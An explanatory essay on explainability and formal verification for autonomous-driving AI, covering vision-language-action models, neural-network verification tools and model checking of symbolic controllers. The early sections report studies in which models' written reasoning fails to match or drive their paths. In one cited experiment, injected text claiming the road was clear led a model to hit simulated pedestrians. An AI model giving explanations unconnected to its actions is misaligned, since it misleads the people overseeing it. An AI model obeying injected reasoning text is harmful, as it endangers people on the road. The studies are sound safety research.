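Vision-language-action models can write down a reason for each manoeuvre, which seems to make it unnecessary to work out the reason by other means. NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026) claims that the traces from its Alpamayo models let engineers "audit exactly why" an AI made a decision. *Une voiture autonome capable de raisonner*, in the trade journal Techniques de l'Ingénieur, suggests that the traces could be used to justify a car's manoeuvre in a lawsuit, but adds that the technology has yet to be proven on the road.

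Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion weights. According to NVIDIA, 32 billion of them process video from up to seven cameras, language context and the car's recent motion to produce a "chain of causation". This is typically a short sentence, such as one about nudging right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. NVIDIA trained an earlier version on driving data to which it had added such explanations, using automatic labelling and human checks, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The other two billion weights form an "action expert", which produces the path by diffusion. It starts from random numbers and refines them repeatedly, ten times in NVIDIA's example code, until they form a drivable path.

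Given all its inputs x, the model first draws the written reasoning c from p(c | x) and then draws the path a from p(a | c, x). Because the second step also depends on x, the action expert can compute the path from the images and the car's motion without using c. Training may then produce a network in which p(a | c, x) is almost the same as p(a | x), so the written reasoning has almost no effect on the path.

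NVIDIA's developers tried to prevent this. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on the company's own reasoning benchmark, but that benchmark compares the text with reference answers and doesn't test whether the path depends on the text.

### What happens when researchers change the reasons

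Song and colleagues trained versions of one model with different information removed and scored their driving from 0 to 100 on recorded scenes. Over three seconds, the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.6, as did the version trained without any reasoning. A version without reasoning or cameras scored 92.9. When the team removed the text about the car's motion and route but kept the cameras and the reasoning, the score fell to 54.6. When they replaced the decision in the finished reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4.

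These results show that the reasoning was unnecessary for a good score, but they also cast doubt on the test. If a model without cameras does as well as one with them, most of the scenes must be solvable by continuing the car's current motion, so reasoning had little chance to help. The same team got more direct evidence by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but the written reasoning still argued for the original direction in every output they inspected.

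Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four finished models and measured how far the path moved. Any edit can disturb a network slightly, even one that keeps the meaning. They therefore subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

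D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the results in metres. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes from the others.

| Change | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Decision rewritten to a different one | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
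| Decision taken from another scene | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning, though even rewriting the decision moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The rewrite still had a considerable effect, moving the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. Deleting the sentence changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 apparently plans much the same path without its reasoning, but a false sentence can divert it from that path.

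In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between models in a driving simulator. They took a piece of ORION's reasoning that had led to braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. It fell by 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by 0.85 metres when the text was just the word "depicts" repeated. ORION's path responded to patterns in the text that were unrelated to its meaning.

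In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, the reasoning did influence the path. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a car ahead on an empty road, the model's vehicle travelled 20 metres less in six seconds than it otherwise would have. They then put obstacles on the simulated road. The model stopped for all of them until they inserted text saying that the road was clear and telling it to accelerate. It then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it still stopped for a stationary car every time. So when reasoning influences the path, an error in the reasoning can cause a crash.

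These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary driving, since NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings in the format the model was designed for, and the reasoning had a smaller but still clear effect. Both teams found that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. Both say the released R1 had not received the reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues note that 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. Neither team tested Alpamayo 2 Super.

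### Reasons that match the path and reasons that produce it

A model's stated reasoning can influence its path without describing it. Manalu and colleagues looked at cases in which the reasoning had not been edited and announced a move to the left or right, then checked whether the path ended on that side. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202, although edits to the meaning of its reasoning had little effect. AutoVLA's reasoning and path may agree because both follow from the driving instruction it also receives.

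The test may be too harsh on Alpamayo. A car that nudges right around a truck can return to the middle of its lane by the end of the path, and if the road curves left, it will finish to the left of its original heading. Even so, an assessor could not have used the announced direction to predict where the path would end.

The reasoning is a more reliable guide to what the model perceives. In over 400 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in the reasoning from the camera images and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, but the path sometimes didn't follow the new decision. An engineer can therefore use the reasoning as a lead when looking for a perception fault, but it is poor evidence of what caused a manoeuvre. It could mislead people in a lawsuit, because a fluent explanation looks the same whether or not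 it is true.

A model's good answers to questions about causes can't replace these experiments. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. A model's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with its path error (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, while the general model Cosmos-Reason-2 answered 71 per cent correctly. The scoring counted any answer it couldn't parse as wrong, so low scores may partly reflect badly formatted replies.

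Developers are trying to strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its driving. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training a planner on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it for faithful reasoning as well as an accurate path. However, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres during half a second of writing. Some developers therefore move the reasoning into the network's internal values, where nobody can read it directly or easily check that it still works as the written version did.

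### Whether to build in readable steps

Aurora prefers to build readable steps into the system. Bagnell argues that if a single undifferentiated network fails to move off at a green light, its developers can only collect more data, retrain and hope. If the system makes separate internal predictions, they can check whether it missed the light, misread its colour, misjudged another driver or chose badly, then correct that part and test it.

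Bagnell also claims that testing each prediction separately takes exponentially less test data. Suppose a traffic light can appear in 20 ways, the surrounding traffic can behave in 20 ways and the junction can have 20 layouts. Testing every combination takes 8,000 cases, but testing three separate predictions takes 60. The saving depends on the errors being independent. If a turning lorry hides the light only at certain junctions, tests of each factor alone will miss the problem. Bagnell writes for Aurora, which sells this approach, and he gives no measurements comparing it with the end-to-end systems the company says it also built.

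Advocates of end-to-end systems object that every hand-chosen interface discards information. A box labelled "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead" omits where the person is looking and whether they are waving the car on. If perception drops a doubtful object from its list, the planner can't allow for it. Training all the parts together lets the network keep whatever helps it drive. On this view, assessors should test how the system drives, much as examiners test human drivers, rather than inspect its internal workings.

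Bagnell concedes that built-in structure would be unnecessary with unlimited data and computing power. He also accepts that readable steps explain only so much. A person can report having thought the light was red without being able to explain why, and he expects no more from a network. But judging a network by its behaviour requires tests that can expose bad reasons, and a model without cameras scored over 92 points on the tests used by Song and colleagues. Until tests reliably catch such cases, readable steps give assessors evidence that a driving score does not, provided the planner depends on those steps.

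### Are symbolic systems transparent in practice?

Anyone can read a single rule, but a system's behaviour comes from many rules acting together. A system with 2,000 rules has almost two million pairs that might interact, and far more groups of three. XCON, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1980s, grew to thousands of rules and became so hard to change that its maintainers had to reorganise it.

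Many planners also contain numbers that are readable but not self-explanatory. Suppose a planner chooses between stopping at the cones and merging ahead of the van by finding the lower cost:

J = w₁·delay + w₂·braking + w₃·closeness

Stopping scores 6 for delay, 3 for braking and 0 for closeness to other vehicles, while merging scores 1, 1 and 4. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, stopping totals 9 and merging totals 10, so the car chooses the lower total and stops. If an engineer lowers the closeness weight to 1.7 because the car is too cautious in other situations, merging totals 8.8 and the car pulls out in front of the van. Every number is visible, but nobody could foresee this result from the new weight without working through the case. As with a network's weights, the only explanation for 1.7 may be that it performed well in tests.

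Symbolic planners have one practical advantage over trained networks. If the vehicle logged the planner's inputs, engineers can replay a decision with one rule or cost term switched off at a time to find exactly which ones changed the outcome. They can also replay a network with an object erased from the images, but they can't switch off an individual reason, because no single weight corresponds to one. However, the planner's replay starts from the recorded list of objects. If a trained perception network missed some traffic cones, the replay will show why the planner drove on but not why the network missed them.

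## What can be proved about a trained network?

It is possible to prove things about a network without understanding why it gives its answers. The weights are fixed after training, so a program can work out what the network does over a whole range of inputs, including inputs nobody has tested. Adversarial examples show why this is worthwhile.

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take an input x and an output f that is above zero when the network makes the right decision for x. The network is robust at x within a distance ε if

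f(x′) > 0 for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each input value i

For a network that chooses between labels, f is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A verification tool proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the range that violates it) or runs out of time.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Most networks that researchers verify consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). The unit is active and outputs z if z is positive, and is inactive and outputs zero if z is negative.

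Suppose a network has two inputs and two such units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

The vehicle brakes when y is above 0. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the units output 0.2 and 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the vehicle brakes. The question is whether it still brakes when both inputs may be off by ε.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds for the values in each layer from the bounds in the layer before. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 between 0.3 and 0.7. Adding these and subtracting 0.2 gives a y between 0.1 and 0.9. Since y can't reach 0, this proves the property for every input in the range.

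With ε = 0.2, the same method puts h₁ between 0 and 0.6, h₂ between 0.1 and 0.9, and y between −0.1 and 1.3. This range for y neither proves nor disproves the property. The lower bound of −0.1 combines the lowest h₁ with the lowest h₂, but no input produces both. h₂ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.2, and h₁ is then 0.2 rather than 0.

Case splitting removes this slack. The second unit is active throughout the range, so only the sign of x₁ − x₂ is open:

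- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit is active and y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2 = 2x₁ − 0.7. Since x₁ is at least 0.4, y is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is inactive and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. Since x₁ is at least 0.4 and x₂ is larger still, y is again at least 0.1.

The vehicle therefore brakes for every input within 0.2. At ε = 0.3 the property is false, because x₁ = x₂ = 0.3 gives y = −0.1.

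A tool can sometimes avoid the split by using better bounds. For any slope a between 0 and 1, max(0, z) is at least a·z, whatever the sign of z. Using this for the first unit gives

y ≥ a(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.2

With a = 0, the right-hand side can fall to −0.1, as before. With a = 1, it equals 2x₁ − 0.7, which is never below 0.1, so the proof doesn't need to split cases. The strongest current tools combine the two ideas. α,β-CROWN, which won this year's contest for such tools, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten its bounds and splits cases where the bounds are still too loose (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

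### Why the number of cases explodes

Each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so n undecided units give 2ⁿ cases. A network with 300 undecided units would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to list. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

In practice, most units never need to be split. Many are either always active or always inactive within a small range around x, and each split narrows the bounds on the rest. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the units before the tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

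A wider range leaves more units undecided, so proof time rises steeply with ε. At one test point, the tool needed 6 seconds to prove robustness within 0.01, 221 seconds within 0.025 and about four hours within 0.1.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, tools of this kind could handle networks with about 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either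 side.

Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot cover every value between the test points. The new tool, Reluplex, extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the property, letting some units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists.

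The tool proved, in just under eight hours in total, that none of the 42 networks tested ever reports "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on four. It also found a fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the network should have advised either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but there was an input for which it advised neither. Signs of this discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

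One result showed why specifications need validation. The team had specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The tool correctly found that thirty-five networks violated this requirement, but the team later judged that the requirement was unnecessary and the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

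Rounding errors also limit the guarantee. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used ordinary floating-point numbers and checked periodically that the errors stayed small. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not make them strictly sound.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test in the annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds for each run, on a single rented machine. The table shows the range of problems in the 2026 edition.

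| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | under 30 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, a classic image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

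The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (93.8 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a much simpler entry, searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds like those above, but never splits cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The gap in proofs between the two shows how much case splitting contributes, though part of it is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

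The figure of 93.8 per cent depends on which problems were selected and would be different for another set of networks, so it does not mean that tools can verify nearly any network. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and including such small networks tends to raise the share solved. The selection of some of the image problems lowers it, because the people who set them removed the cases that simple bounds could already prove.

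A more useful measure for a vision network is its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a tool proves that no change within ε alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report this for six networks that one of the organisers had trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255, less than one per cent of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, another network had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. Achieving the stronger guarantee greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, even though people would hardly notice either change.

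Larger networks were harder to verify, even among these networks. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

Driving models are far larger. Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion weights, is about 250 times the size of VGG-16. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that robustness tools limit either the number of units in the network or the number of inputs that may change. The competition has since raised both limits, but the networks in it that are closest in design to current driving models are vision transformers with two or three layers. These label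 only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

The tools also contain errors. In the 2026 main track, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so the organisers hide counterexamples in some problems. If a tool claims a proof for one of these, it has a bug. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such proofs matter more as users become less familiar with the tools. Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded wrong answers, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months.

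### Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

A deeper obstacle, which faster tools would not remove, is that nobody knows how to write some requirements as formulas over a network's inputs. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" as inequalities on the inputs. The inputs of a camera network are brightness values, and no known formula over 150,528 of them is true for images that contain a pedestrian and false for all others. A person may be crouching, carrying a mattress or half hidden by a van, and each of these can produce an enormous variety of pixel patterns.

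Bensalem and colleagues define the error that an assessor would like to bound as

G = Σ P(x) · [N(x) ≠ t(x)]

where N(x) is the network's answer for input x, t(x) the true answer, P(x) the probability of meeting x in use, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Proving that G is zero would require t in a form that a computer can evaluate for every image. If engineers had such a formula, they could install it in the car and would not need the network. In practice they know t only for images that people have labelled, and they have only an estimate of P.

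Local robustness avoids the problem by taking the correct answer from a labelled image and requiring the network to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of it. The proof therefore covers only small changes to known images, and gives no assurance about a fallen motorcycle if none of those images shows one. Robustness also does not guarantee correctness. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is robust at every image of a pedestrian but wrong about all other images.

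The proved ranges are very small when the change is physical. One set of competition problems asks whether an indoor robot's network still recognises an object after the camera moves. The examples given are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, for images of 32 by 56 pixels. A turn of one degree is 4,000 times as large. Proofs over ranges this small do not come close to covering the camera changes in the robot benchmarks.

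Researchers can enlarge the range by using a network to generate the images. In another set of problems, a trained generator takes a distance and a few numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second trained network estimates the distance from the image. The tool checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a range of settings. This property is about distance in the world, which is what a safety engineer cares about. However, the proof shows only that the two networks agree. If the generator draws vehicles badly, or never draws a white lorry against a bright sky, the proof gives no assurance about distance estimates for real vehicles.

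Bensalem and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot deliver a real guarantee for perception and that engineers should aim for provable statements about the probability of failure. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects, positions and motion. They propose instead to prove properties at that level, treating the network as a component whose output may be wrong by a stated amount.

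### Proving something about the whole machine

Closed-loop verification follows this second route. It covers the repeated cycle in which a machine senses, acts and senses again from its new position. The proof represents the camera network with a model of its errors.

Consider an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. Let p be its sideways distance from the line in metres, and let the camera network report p + e, where e is the error. In each step, the controller steers back by a fraction k of the reported distance, so the new position is

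p′ = p − k(p + e) = (1 − k)p − ke

If the error never exceeds E metres, then |p′| ≤ (1 − k)|p| + kE. With k = 0.2, E = 2 and a start 5 metres from the line, the aircraft is at most 4.4 metres away after one step. Repeating the calculation shows that it never goes beyond 5 metres and ends up within about 2 metres of the line. The argument doesn't involve pixels, and it would hold for any network whose error stays within E.

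A real aircraft also has a heading, a speed and wheels that respond with a delay, so one line of algebra is not enough. Tools instead compute reachable sets. They start with all the positions and headings the aircraft might have, calculate a set that contains every state it could reach in the next step, and repeat. If no set touches the edge of the taxiway, the aircraft stays on the taxiway for all the steps calculated. Each set is slightly too large, for the same reason that interval bounds are loose, and the excess can build up until the tool can no longer prove a true property.

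The best-known studies of this kind concern TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from camera images. One approach uses an image generator, which in the version Kaulen and colleagues describe takes in the distance, the heading error and two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs, few enough for existing tools to handle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which introduced the approach, proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so the paper also measures how well the generator reproduces plausible images.

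The competition uses the joined network, which has 203,000 parameters, to test a useful intermediate step. The tool has to prove that in each small region of positions and headings, the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula:

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

Here x holds the inputs, and l and u are the margins. Once the tool has proved this, the analysis of the aircraft's motion can use the formula and its margins in place of the network. The margins make the analysis less precise but keep it valid.

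The other approach measures the network's errors instead of generating images. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted aircraft positions into a few classes and counted how often TaxiNet mistook one class for another on test images. They put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the taxiing aircraft and used model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway. This works for a network of any size because the analysis uses only the network's outputs. The accuracy of the calculated probability depends on how representative the test images are.

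Such a calculation can be badly wrong if it treats errors in successive images as independent. Suppose one image in 100 produces a serious error, and five errors in a row push the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability that any given five successive images all produce errors is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the cause is a long shadow that stays in view, an error in one image makes errors in the next four likely, and the probability may be closer to one in 100.

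An engineer can set a limit such as the E above from data by conformal prediction. For example, the engineer can measure the network's error on 999 held-out images and use the 990th smallest as the limit. The error on a new image then stays within the limit with a probability of at least 99 per cent, regardless of the network's internal structure. Zheng and colleagues cite recent work that lets the limit vary with the machine's state, which helps if a network is accurate near the centre line but poor further away. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, which the calculation does not detect.

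When a network works from measured states instead of images, closed-loop proofs can cover every state in a region without an image model. The smallest network in the table above belongs to a problem of this kind. The tool has to show that an energy-like function of the quadrotor's position and motion keeps decreasing until the craft settles. To keep the problem simple, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proof applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

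An underwater vehicle combines all these difficulties. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, used one as a test case in its Assured Autonomy programme, which Farrell and colleagues summarise. The vehicle, a low-cost model called BlueROV, follows a pipe or cable and must avoid obstacles. It has no satellite positioning, receives sensor updates slowly, and drifts with currents that its designers cannot predict. A trained network labels the regions of its sonar images. The project verified the networks for this task and parts of the closed loop, checked its models in simulation, and left other risks to runtime monitors and fault handling. The proofs therefore support a safety argument for the mission without proving that the whole mission is safe.

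The project used online reachability to account for currents, computing the reachable set during the dive from the latest estimates. This can greatly reduce the drift that must be allowed for. If designers know only that a current may push the vehicle up to 0.3 metres per second in any direction, they must allow for 3 metres of drift over ten seconds. If the vehicle has estimated the current to within 0.05 metres per second, it can correct for the known part and allow for only half a metre. Each result holds only for the period the calculation covers, and only if the estimate of the current is right.

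## What can be proved about a symbolic system?

Because the rules of a symbolic system are explicit, an engineer can trace each requirement to the rule that is supposed to satisfy it. The engineer can also list the situations the system distinguishes and the steps that lead from one to another. If the list is finite, a program can check all of it. If the system violates a requirement, the program returns the steps that led to the violation, in terms such as "signalling" and "gap blocked". Tools for verifying neural networks also return counterexamples, but these are lists of input numbers and don't show which weight is at fault.

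### Checking a lane-change controller

The standard method is model checking, which searches every state that a system can reach. Consider a controller with three modes: keep, signal and change. It reads one fact about the road, which is whether the gap in the next lane is clear or blocked. Three modes and two gap values give six states. Other drivers can open or close the gap at any moment, so the model allows either value after every step. The rules are:

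- In keep mode, the controller may start signalling if the gap is clear. Otherwise it stays in keep mode.
- In signal mode, it changes lane at the next step.
- In change mode, it returns to keep mode at the next step, in its new lane.

Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states:

□(blocked → ○¬change)

Here □ means "at every step", → means "if … then", ○ means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". In words, whenever the gap is blocked, the car is not changing lane at the next step.

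The model checker starts in keep mode and follows all 14 possible transitions. It finds a violation in three steps: keep with the gap clear, signal with the gap blocked, change. Another car moves into the gap while the indicator is flashing, and the controller changes lane anyway. The fault is in the second rule, which applies whether or not the gap is clear. An engineer can correct it to "in signal mode, change lane if the gap is clear, otherwise keep signalling". A second search, again of only 14 transitions, shows that the three states with a blocked gap now lead only to keep or signal. The requirement therefore holds for every possible drive, however long.

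The proof doesn't rule out a collision, because the gap can still close once the car has started to move across. The stronger requirement □(change → clear) fails for this reason. The controller could satisfy it only by never changing lane, because it can't control other drivers. The model would need to include distances and speeds to show that a gap is too long for another driver to close in time.

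Temporal logic can also express that something must eventually happen, written ◇. The requirement □(signal → ◇change) means that whenever the car signals, it eventually changes lane. It fails here too, because the gap might stay blocked for ever. A requirement can combine both kinds. In an example from Quartey, a robot must reach the sofa while avoiding part of the room, which one could write as ◇sofa ∧ □¬region, where ∧ means "and". A goal that describes only the final state can't express that the robot must avoid the region along the way.

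### Vehicles that join a convoy

In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied model checking to working vehicle software. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about 5 metres apart. To join, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells a member of the platoon to open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement to the joining vehicle, whose driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then closes the distance, and automatic steering takes over once the vehicle is within 20 metres of the one in front.

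The team wrote the decision-making part of each vehicle as a belief-desire-intention agent. A "belief" is an entry in the program's list of current facts, a "desire" is a goal, and an "intention" is a task it is carrying out. Each plan states the goals and beliefs under which the program may use it. For example, the program can use the lane-change plan only if it has the goal of joining and the belief that the leader has agreed. The reasons for an action are therefore part of the program, and a tool can check them. With the names shortened, one requirement is:

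□(G join → (¬D change_lane W B agreement))

G marks a goal, D an action, B a belief, and W means "unless". The formula means that a vehicle with the goal of joining does not start to change lane unless it believes that the leader has agreed. The team checked the case in which the agreement never arrives. Their model checker, AJPF, which Dennis and Michael Fisher had helped to develop, ran the vehicle's control program itself, not a simplified copy. It tried every combination of incoming messages and sensor reports, which took about 12 hours.

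Checking a whole platoon in this way was not feasible, so the team modelled a leader and three followers by hand as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Another tool, Uppaal, checked these in under three seconds and showed, for example, that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after the gap has opened. The team also proved that the two sets of results can be combined. The 12-hour check had ignored timing and let messages arrive after any delay, so it covered everything the real surroundings could do and more.

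The proofs leave out the braking and steering controllers, which the team regarded as a matter for standard control theory. They also leave out two procedures for delayed communication, one to keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay and one to dissolve it if the delay persists. Including these procedures increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property. This second omission is serious because vehicles 5 metres apart depend on fast communication.

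The requirements are also about the program's beliefs rather than facts. One of them states that a vehicle never switches on automatic speed control if it never believes it has changed lane. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports a lane change, the program can switch on speed control in the wrong lane without violating this requirement.

Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers also used model checking on the decisions of Care-O-bot, a household robot controlled by groups of high-level rules. The researchers provided support for verifying new behaviours that users define, too.

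### Writing traffic rules as formulas

Temporal logic suits many traffic rules because they specify what a driver must do and how soon. Suppose a rule requires drivers to restore a safe distance promptly after another car cuts in. An engineer could write this as □(cut_in → ◇≤3 safe), where ◇≤3 means "within three seconds". A computer can check the formula against a model or a recorded drive, but the engineer has to choose three seconds as the meaning of "promptly".

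The 2016 platooning proofs assumed that every lane change was carried out safely. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, replaced this assumption with explicit rules about space. Each vehicle has a reservation, which covers the road it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. It can also place a claim on part of the next lane, much as a driver uses an indicator. The basic safety rule is:

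¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

"Ego" is the vehicle in question, re(c) is the reservation of vehicle c, ∃ means "there is", and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road in view". The formula means that no other vehicle's reservation overlaps ego's. A second formula detects whether ego's claim overlaps another vehicle's claim or reservation, so the controller can respond before turning the claim into a reservation. During the lane change, the vehicle holds space in both lanes.

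The agent program needed only minor changes, and the team did not have to repeat the earlier proofs about its decisions. In the model, however, the motorway is infinitely long and there are no distances in metres, so others must establish how much road a real vehicle needs to stop.

City traffic is harder to formalise. Farrell and colleagues describe a research programme that models urban traffic abstractly to reason about it logically. The programme also aims to build agents that can resolve conflicts between ambiguous rules and competing goals. Resolving such conflicts is partly a legal and moral matter, which cannot be settled by proof.

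### Deriving a safe following distance

The law in many countries requires drivers to take "reasonable care" without defining it in numbers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is an attempt to do so. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. It formalises five common-sense rules:

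- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS is designed so that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it.

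The rule for following another car is based on a worst case. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at a rate of up to B. The rear car, travelling at v_r, may accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method, notes that no real car could follow a rule that left out the response time.

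During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. The front car stops after v_f²/2B. The rear car must stop short of the front car, so the required distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

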